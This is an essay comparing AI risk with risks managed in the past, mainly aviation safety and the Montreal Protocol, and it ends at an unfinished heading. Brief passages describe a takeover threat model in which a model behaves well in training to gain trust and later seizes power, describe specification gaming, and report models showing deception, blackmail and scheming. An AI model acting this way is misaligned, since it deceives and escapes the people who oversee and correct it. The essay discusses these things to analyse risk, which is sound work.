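# How hard technological risks were managed in the past, and whether AI can be managed the same way

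## What is the argument from past successes?

Over the twentieth century people brought several large dangers under control without finding a simple fix for any of them. Commercial flying was dangerous at first and became very safe. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Health workers eradicated smallpox. The nuclear powers have built tens of thousands of warheads but have not used one in war since 1945. Writers on AI sometimes cite this record to argue that AI can be managed too, even if nobody discovers how to make it safe by design.

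Most of these dangers still exist. Aircraft still crash, though rarely, and nuclear warheads remain in their silos. A managed risk is a danger that continuing effort has kept at a tolerable level but that no single invention has removed.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, put the argument to a wide public in July 2023, in a post called "The risks of AI are real but manageable", which the Boston Global Forum excerpted in *Bill Gates* (2023). Many of the problems that AI causes have a historical precedent, he wrote, and people can learn from what worked before. The best reason to think they could manage the risks was that they had done it already. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

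1. Some technological dangers were hard problems with no clean technical solution.
2. People managed them anyway, through time, lasting institutions and coordination between rivals.
3. AI is like those dangers in the respects that mattered.
4. So people can probably manage AI, even if alignment is hard.

This is an argument by analogy, so true premises make the conclusion more likely but don't guarantee it. The first premise is the least controversial. The second is a claim about causes, and it could be false even where the outcome was good, if that outcome was partly due to luck. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because a critic can accept the claims about aircraft and ozone and still think that AI moves too fast, or that its failures would be too hard to recover from, for the same methods to work.

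### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system on vast amounts of material and then on tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then see how it behaves. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this process to growing something rather than building it.

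*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working system to do harm, from misalignment, where the system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions even though everyone involved meant well. Misalignment can arise through specification gaming, where the system scores well on its stated objective by following the letter of the instruction while defeating its purpose.

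In a weak system that is a nuisance, but researchers fear it in a strong one because the system might be able to resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the published accounts of how this could happen. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account, a model behaves well during training so that its developers trust and deploy it, then seizes power later, when they can no longer stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption.

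Amodei considers misalignment a real risk because models have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and because the combination of intelligence, agency and poor controllability is dangerous whatever the exact mechanism. But he rejects the claim that training inevitably produces systems that seek power. He thinks its supporters mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof.

The definition's distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters for the comparison with history. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on this distinction. People can investigate a costly failure and do better next time, but as Grey and Segerie note, nobody can learn from an existential one, so it has to be prevented. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to defend for AI accidents that leave a functioning society behind than for a permanent loss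 of control.

### Difficulty and odds

Whether people solve a problem in time depends on more than how hard it is. They may be more likely to solve a very hard problem in sixty years than a moderately hard one in three years with several competitors who each fear coming second.

In a Davos discussion in January 2026, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis distinguished between how hard technical safety is and how likely developers are to achieve it. He called it "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He was sure that the best minds would solve it if they worked together and had enough time, but nobody has secured those conditions. He also said that they might not get that time, and that separate projects racing one another would find it much harder to make their systems safe.

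According to the argument from past successes, alignment may be hard, but the odds of success can still be good because people have coped with hard problems before. To refute this, a critic has to show that people will lack the time, institutions or coordination to solve the problem, not just that it is hard.

### Amodei's last minute, and Mowshowitz's reply

Amodei ends *The Adolescence of Technology* with a version of the argument. Most of the essay describes dangers, such as AI systems that escape control, terrorists with expert help from AI, dictators with constant surveillance, and an economy that no longer needs most workers. He thinks that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields could be as little as one or two years away. He writes that the coming years will be impossibly hard, but he believes that people can win because humanity "has a way of" finding the strength and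 good sense to come through when things look darkest, "seemingly at the last minute".

He draws on the courage he has seen as a researcher and a citizen, and on some encouraging signs today: thousands of people working on safety, companies that accept a commercial cost to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, and a few early laws. Those are reasons to think the effort has begun. But with the words "has a way of", he makes a larger claim, that there is a regular pattern in how crises end. He names no historical case and offers no other evidence for that claim in the passage.

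The essay also rules out much of what premise 2 relies on. Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. (Gates had also opposed a pause in 2023 because criminals would not observe one, as Fortune (2023) reported.) Amodei does think democracies could gain a few years by denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment. They could use that time to build more carefully, with common legal rules for their own companies. He has also proposed regulating AI along the lines of aviation. He is left hoping to succeed with little extra time and no agreement between the main rivals, which is harder than what most of the historical successes had to achieve.

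Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, answered in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's strategy relies on a history of pulling through at the last minute, "like Inspector Clouseau, The Flash or Buffy the Vampire Slayer."

In fiction, a bungling detective, a superhero and a girl who hunts vampires escape every week because their writers need them for the next episode, so their escapes are not evidence that last-minute rescues are reliable. Real history isn't scripted, but inferences from it are subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole class of cases from those that turned out well.

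The joke only partly refutes the argument, because some rescues, such as the eradication of smallpox, did happen. But it is a fair criticism of Amodei's sentence, which asserts the pattern without giving cases. Mowshowitz puts the chance of Amodei's "powerful AI" arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%, so he expects it later than Amodei does. He is still much more pessimistic about the outcome, because he doubts that the measures Amodei considers possible are anywhere near sufficient. He also quotes a sharper complaint from Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, that AI leaders predict superhuman minds within a few years while suggesting that this leaves time to get alignment right by trial and error.

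### "Can" and "will"

The argument from past successes has a weak version, that people can manage the risks of AI, and a strong version, that they will, or probably will. Amodei moves from the weak version to the strong one within a sentence or two, from the belief that "we can win" to the claim that humanity generally tends to prevail.

One well-documented success is enough to show that people can govern a dangerous technology with no clean fix, which answers a fatalist who thinks nothing can be done. Showing that success is probable requires a success rate, which means also counting the failures and deciding which past cases resemble AI closely enough to include. Conclusion 4 contains the word "probably", so it makes this stronger claim, and a handful of admired examples cannot support it alone.

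In 2023 Gates mostly made the weak form of the argument. In the passage that CNN (2023) quoted, he was optimistic because "history shows that it's possible to solve the challenges created by new technologies". *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a still weaker and more careful claim. It argues that people can govern technologies because people make them, but grants that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI. One of its three cases went badly. American courts distrusted the polygraph, or lie detector, from the 1920s onward, and scientists repeatedly mobilised to keep it out of trials, but employers bought it anyway. By 1983 a congressional research office estimated that people outside the federal government were administering more than a million tests a year for hiring alone. Critics understood the device's defects and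 legislatures had a remedy available, but effective control took a very long time.

Gates has since moved away from the comparison. In an essay of August 2026, which a columnist reposted as *Guest essay*, he calls analogies to the effects of past innovations "misleading", because people have no experience with a technology that spreads this quickly or can think and move like a human. CTV News reports his example that the shift from farms to offices took generations and created jobs that still needed human thought. The essay is mainly about work rather than loss of control, but its objection, which is chiefly about speed, directly challenges premise 3. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "right now we are not preparing for it." That view is consistent with the weak version of the argument but hard to reconcile with the strong one.

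### The timing condition

Two intervals make the question of speed precise. Lead time is the time between the first credible warning and the point at which the harm becomes severe or irreversible. Warning-to-action time is the time between the first credible warning and the first binding measure that addresses the danger. A third interval follows the measure, since a law or treaty changes little on the day it comes into force: factories need refitting, inspectors need training, old equipment has to wear out. Write *L* for the lead time, *A* for the warning-to-action time and *E* for the time the measure needs to take effect. Success then requires

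*A* + *E* < *L*.

Suppose that governments take eight years to agree on a measure (*A*) and that it needs another twelve to work (*E*). If the lead time (*L*) is twenty-five years, they have five to spare. If it is ten, they fail however good the measure is. Meeting the deadline does not guarantee success, because a prompt measure can still be useless. But luck aside, the probability of managing a danger in time cannot be higher than the probability that *A* + *E* is less than *L*. A harder problem usually makes *A* + *E* larger, because it takes longer to agree on and longer to fix.

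Early genetic engineering gives a sense of *A*. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists led by Paul Berg warned that recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, might produce dangerous microbes, and they called for a voluntary halt to the research. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the biologists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to propose safety rules. Official guidelines for federally funded laboratories followed in June 1976, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in February 1977 after months of public hearings. It took two years to get from the meeting to a local law, in a small field whose leading scientists had themselves asked for restraint.

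Amodei's plan to withhold chips is an attempt to change the other side of the inequality by lengthening *L*. Such attempts can backfire. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers in American journals, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the matter seriously.

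The lead time also depends on which warning is counted as the first. Samuel Butler imagined the rise of machines in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that Alan Turing cited the book when he wrote about machines taking control. Counting from Butler would give AI a lead time of more than 150 years, but most of it would be useless, because nobody in Butler's time could have written a rule that addressed the danger. The word "credible" has to exclude such warnings, and deciding which warnings are credible takes judgement.

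### Why these four cases

Aviation, the ozone layer, smallpox and nuclear weapons illustrate different parts of premise 2. Aviation is the main example of a technology made safer while in use, as engineers and regulators studied crashes and corrected their causes. In the ozone agreement, governments accepted costs to prevent a harm that was still mostly in the future. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for restraint between rivals, since each side held back while believing that the other might destroy it.

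Smallpox was a natural disease, so it strictly falls outside premise 1, but it belongs with the other cases for what it shows about institutions and coordination. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. For most of the 184 years between, smallpox kept killing people even though the world had an effective vaccine. It ended after a campaign reached every country where the virus still spread, with the United States and the Soviet Union both contributing during the Cold War. The comparison with AI is loose, because no industry was earning money from the spread of smallpox and the virus was not becoming more capable each year during the campaign.

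## How did commercial flying become safe?

Learning from crashes in this way is called iteration. Commercial flying has been getting safer for more than half a century, and there are good statistics on the improvement.

### The fall in risk

The best-known long-run figures come from Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT who has updated them several times. He published the latest version with Jan Reig Torra in 2024. It covers scheduled passenger flights worldwide, and MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, lists the results:

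| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

For each period, Barnett divides the number of passengers who died by the number who boarded, which gives the average risk of dying each time a passenger boards a flight. He counts deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks, but not from Covid-19 caught on aircraft, which he and Reig Torra estimated separately at about 4,760 worldwide.

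Barnett used to prefer a different measure, the death risk on a randomly chosen flight. Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, explained that this measure weights each crash by the share of passengers who died, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts the same whether the plane is full or two-thirds empty. Because large aircraft carry more passengers, the measure misstates the risk to a typical passenger if large and small aircraft crash at different rates. For 2008–14, the risk for rich countries was 1 in 25 million, whether measured per flight or per boarding. For the least developed countries, it was 1 in 700,000 per flight but 1 in a million per boarding.

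The risk per boarding has fallen by about 7% a year, or roughly half every decade. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), a reprint of a Flight Safety Foundation article, reports that the annual rate of decline did not slow as flying got safer, although one might expect the easiest improvements to come first. Single years are a poor guide to the trend because deaths vary so much. MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* counts 12 deaths in 2017 and 473 in 2018.

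By recent standards, 2025 was a bad year. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, counted 387 deaths on scheduled flights, up from 72 in 2023 (ICAO, 2025) and 296 in 2024, although fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four. The 2025 toll comes to 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about 1 in 12.8 million. That is slightly worse than Barnett's figure for 2018–2022, though ICAO's total includes people on the ground.

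Most of the dead were victims of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Calder's *How safe was air travel in 2025?* reports the preliminary finding that the engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position. The second-worst accident was a collision over Washington in January, which killed 67.

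IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses different definitions and counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal. Its five-year averages, which reduce the effect of the bad year, show one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

The global figures average over large differences between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and in 2018–2022 passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft design alone probably can't explain a gap that wide.

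Barnett measures the trend but does not claim to explain it. He suggests that better technology, training and the work of safety agencies all contributed. The history of individual reforms supports this, but nobody has established how much of the 39-fold improvement each reform produced.

### From crash to new rule

After an aircraft crashes, independent investigators work out why and publish the cause. The regulator then writes a new rule, and airlines and manufacturers apply it to every aircraft or crew it covers. Two disasters in the 1950s show this basic procedure taking shape.

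In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers looked for a cause. They didn't find one, so they modified the aircraft to guard against the causes they thought likely, especially fire, and flights resumed in March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

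Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out again to reproduce the rise and fall in pressure on each flight. They used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have exploded when it failed. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had already made, the cabin split from the corner of an opening in its skin. The Royal Navy had meanwhile raised much of the wreckage of the Comet that crashed off Elba, and it showed the same kind of failure. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a crack grow even though no single load is large enough to break the metal.

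De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its test section had lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier subjected that section to a much higher pressure, which unintentionally strengthened the metal around its weak points. The test therefore greatly overstated how long the aircraft carrying passengers would last. A public inquiry published its findings in February 1955, so rival manufacturers could use them too. De Havilland gave later Comets thicker skin and rounder openings, and regulators began to require structures that could survive a crack in one part.

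On 30 June 1956 two American airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were outside the airspace where controllers kept aircraft apart, and their crews were relying on "see and avoid", the rule that pilots should look out for other traffic. The official investigation concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. Airliners had become too fast and too numerous for pilots to rely on this rule alone.

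Congress paid for more radar and controllers, but the military and civilian authorities still ran separate systems. In the spring of 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed another 61 people. The Federal Aviation Act, passed that August, created a single agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power over safety rules and the use of airspace. The law came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, and a modern radar network took many more years.

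### Finding out what happened

The Comet investigators had to reconstruct the accidents from wreckage because the aircraft had no flight recorders. David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the Comet problem, proposed a device that would record the crew's voices and the instrument readings. American regulators required data recorders on large high-flying airliners from 1958 and voice recorders from the mid-1960s. With both, investigators could compare what the aircraft did with what the pilots thought it was doing.

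In 1951 ICAO adopted international rules for accident investigations as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. The country where a crash happens normally investigates it, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. Under the rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame are separate. The United States went further in 1974 by taking its investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), out of the Department of Transportation, which contains the regulator, the FAA. The board can recommend changes but can't impose them, so it has no rules of its own to defend and can criticise the FAA freely.

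Governments often fail to meet these obligations. IATA found that for accidents between 2019 and 2023, investigators had completed only 63% of the reports the convention requires. The share was 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region. Completing reports does not guarantee safety, however. The former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, at 81%, and still had more accidents per flight than the world average.

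Learning from crashes also means that people can die from a hazard that some pilots already know about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

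NASA has run a confidential incident reporting scheme for the FAA since 1976. The FAA gave NASA the job because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in an account of an incident, and NASA analysts remove the names before sharing it. To encourage reports, the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

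Investigators also found that some crews had crashed aircraft that had little or nothing wrong with them. In December 1978 a United DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had noticed that fuel was low but had not pressed the point hard enough. The NTSB recommended that airlines train captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, and United began a full programme in 1981. Most airlines now teach a version of this training, called crew resource management, alongside simulator practice for emergencies that a pilot may never face.

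### One failure in a billion hours

Before a new aircraft model can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the design is safe. For systems such as flight controls, the usual target is for any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Historically, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so system failures of all kinds could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred distinct ways of failing catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them:

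(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the overall chance of a crash, which also depends on weather, pilots and maintenance.

No manufacturer can fly enough hours to confirm a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour and its backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in a billion, provided the failures are independent.

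That condition does not always hold. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The designers had treated the loss of all three as practically impossible. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Calculations can only include the failures that engineers have thought of, so they supplement experience rather than replace it.

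### From accidents to precursors

As flying gets safer, investigators have fewer crashes to learn from. IATA's five-year average is now six fatal accidents a year worldwide, and those six may have little in common. Adrian Young, a safety consultant whom Calder quotes, concludes that the industry has to learn from the precursors of accidents before the accidents happen.

After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate in American aviation by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue this goal. The team studied past accidents for common causes, estimated how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk, and chose those that would reduce it most for the effort required. One priority was getting airlines to install equipment that warns pilots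 of high ground ahead, because crews had repeatedly flown working aircraft into mountains.

The team then increasingly studied ordinary flights. Airlines download flight data after landing and search it for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or a cockpit alarm that sounds repeatedly near the same hill. Since 2007 they have pooled much of this data with the FAA, on the understanding that the FAA won't use it to punish them. With the combined data, airlines and the FAA can find patterns too faint for one airline to notice.

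According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST's work, so the figure doesn't measure CAST's effect alone. CAST then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. After a crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in February 2009, no accident involving an American passenger airliner killed more than one person for almost sixteen years.

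That run ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided on the jet's approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington. Warning signs had been in the records for years. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. In 85 cases, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Much of this evidence came from a voluntary reporting system of the kind the industry had spent decades building.

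In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) writes that a helicopter at the maximum recommended height over the eastern riverbank would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner approaching the runway involved. FAA managers were supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce any record of these reviews. The board also criticised the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, nearly seventy years after the Grand Canyon collision.

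NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA had not acted on warnings from its own local controllers. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash, and it removed the dangerous stretch of route from its charts on 14 March, three days after the board published urgent recommendations. The board issued 50 recommendations in all. The FAA could have changed the route years earlier, since it already had the data, but nobody with the authority to act had analysed it properly.

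### Why competitors cooperated

Airlines compete on fares, but they have strong reasons to share what they know about safety. A crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, so one airline's accident can cost its rivals money. Competing airlines also fly the same models, so a defect that one finds is probably in the others' fleets too. Manufacturers risk lawsuits, cancelled orders and the grounding of every aircraft of a type. Insurers pay for wrecked aircraft and for claims by victims' families, which gives them reason to charge more to an airline with a poor record. Pilots, unlike the managers of most hazardous businesses, risk their own lives in an accident.

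As part of this cooperation, IATA requires airlines to pass a safety audit to be members. Airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines not on it. The audit may explain only part of this difference, because well-run airlines in well-regulated countries are more likely to pass it.

These incentives don't protect every passenger equally. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, new airlines entered the market. *Airline Safety* found that their death risk per flight in 1979–86 was on average twelve times that of the established domestic airlines, although most of the new airlines had no fatal accidents. American jet travel still became safer over the period, but probably by less than it would have without deregulation. A company with little experience and tight finances may take risks that an established one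 would not, which hurts the reputation of the whole industry.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. By then the American certification system had been operating for sixty years, and Boeing had been building 737s for half a century.

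The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but the software used only one at a time. On both flights, a false reading triggered MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down as the pilots struggled to pull it up.

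Several safeguards had failed before either aircraft took off. During development Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but did not properly reassess the danger. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counteract it within seconds. It also left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had never heard of it. Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as nearly identical to older models, because airlines would then not have to pay for simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training.

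The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. This was an old practice, and the agency could hardly check every part of an airliner itself. But congressional investigators found that FAA officials who approved the aircraft did not fully understand the software, partly because Boeing had withheld information about it.

The response to the first crash was also inadequate. The FAA told airlines how pilots should react, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged that the warning to pilots would control the risk while Boeing worked. It left the aircraft in service with the fatal defect uncorrected, as the authorities had done when they let the Comet fly again in 1954. The fleet was grounded only after a second crash.

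Regulators then kept the MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare readings from both sensors and limited how far it could move the tail, and regulators required pilots to train for it in simulators. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees and required companies to disclose more about critical software. These corrections were thorough, but they came only after the second crash. The case shows that an established safety system can deteriorate while its accident record is still excellent, because crashes are now so rare that a weakened check may go unnoticed for years.

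### What the method required

Aviation's method depended on a very large number of flights. Airlines now make about 38 million a year, so even a rare fault eventually appears. Aircraft models also stay in service for decades, so the lesson from one crash is still useful for thousands of similar aircraft by the time a new rule takes effect.

The loss of an airliner is also impossible to overlook, and the wreckage and recorders usually let investigators find a physical cause or a human mistake. People can define and count most precursors to accidents, such as two aircraft flying too close together. When a cause stayed hidden, as with the Comet in early 1954, the method didn't work until investigators found it.

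Above all, society survived every accident. The deadliest in aviation history, the collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife in March 1977, killed 583 people. Investigators, regulators and airlines were still there to learn from it, and they had time to make later flights safer. Passengers died while the industry learned, and in the decade of the Tenerife collision, someone who boarded an airliner was about 39 times as likely to die as a passenger in 2018–2022.

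## Why did the agreement to protect the ozone layer work?

Damage to the ozone layer builds up over decades and takes decades to reverse, so governments could not wait to see all of it before acting, unlike airlines, which could learn from crashes because each one ended quickly and left the rest of the system working. When governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible, the case against those chemicals still rested largely on forecasts. Countries have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

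Few people dispute that the agreement worked, but diplomats, lawyers and economists disagree about why. The answer affects which other problems the agreement could be a model for.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. The ozone in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers sold from the 1930s, first for refrigerators and later for spray cans, foams and electronics cleaning. They don't burn, they aren't poisonous in ordinary use and they react with almost nothing.

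That stability lets them reach the stratosphere. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. Once they rise high enough, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, transfers it to a free oxygen atom and is left unchanged. It is a catalyst, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a harmless compound.

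A related process destroys ozone much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from compounds that are harmless to ozone. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at those heights within weeks, which no scientist had predicted.

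### From a theory to a treaty

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* in *Nature*. They predicted that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Manufacturers called the theory unproven. DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

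American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half without waiting for the evidence, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In 1978, four years after the paper, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants and simple pumps did the same job cheaply. But their use in refrigeration, foams and electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

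International talks stalled because each side wanted a rule that it had already met. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity that was well above its own companies' level. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks but not to cut CFCs.

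Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Satellite records confirmed that the thinning covered the continent. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. NASA's lowest Antarctic reading fell from 194 units in 1979 to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985.

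Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disputes the common view that the ozone hole produced the treaty. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he writes that scientists in 1987 were still arguing over whether chlorine, solar activity or a change in air currents had caused the hole, so delegates set it aside and bargained over forecasts for the whole planet. His account covers only what the delegates discussed, and the hole probably did affect the politicians and voters behind them.

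The Americans first asked for an eventual cut in CFCs of about 95%, and the Europeans for little more than a freeze. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed a compromise, the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The protocol let the Soviet Union count factories it was already building under its five-year plan toward its 1986 level.

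Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) was highest. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. Governments then went much further than they had at Montreal. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved that deadline up to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Later amendments added other chemicals, and the most recent, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers gases that warm the climate but do not deplete ozone.

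### How the treaty worked

Governments set limits on each country's consumption, which they defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Under the agreement, a country that made no CFCs was still responsible for those it imported. Negotiators weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and limited the total, so a country could begin with whichever uses were cheapest to give up. They phased in the cuts over years, which gave companies time to redesign their products.

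Members also agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later to refuse goods such as refrigerators that contained them. Without this rule, producers could have moved to a country that hadn't joined and sold their CFCs from there.

Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators too. Those that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years. China and India still refused to join until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

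Expert panels had to review the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology at least every four years. Members could then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, though in practice they have always decided by consensus. The change would bind every member without each parliament having to ratify it again. Only adding a new chemical required a formal amendment. Within five years, members had used this process to turn the 50% cut agreed in 1987 into a commitment to a complete phase-out.

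The members were also pragmatic when a country failed to comply. When Russia said in the mid-1990s that it would miss the 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and arranged money to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

### Competing explanations

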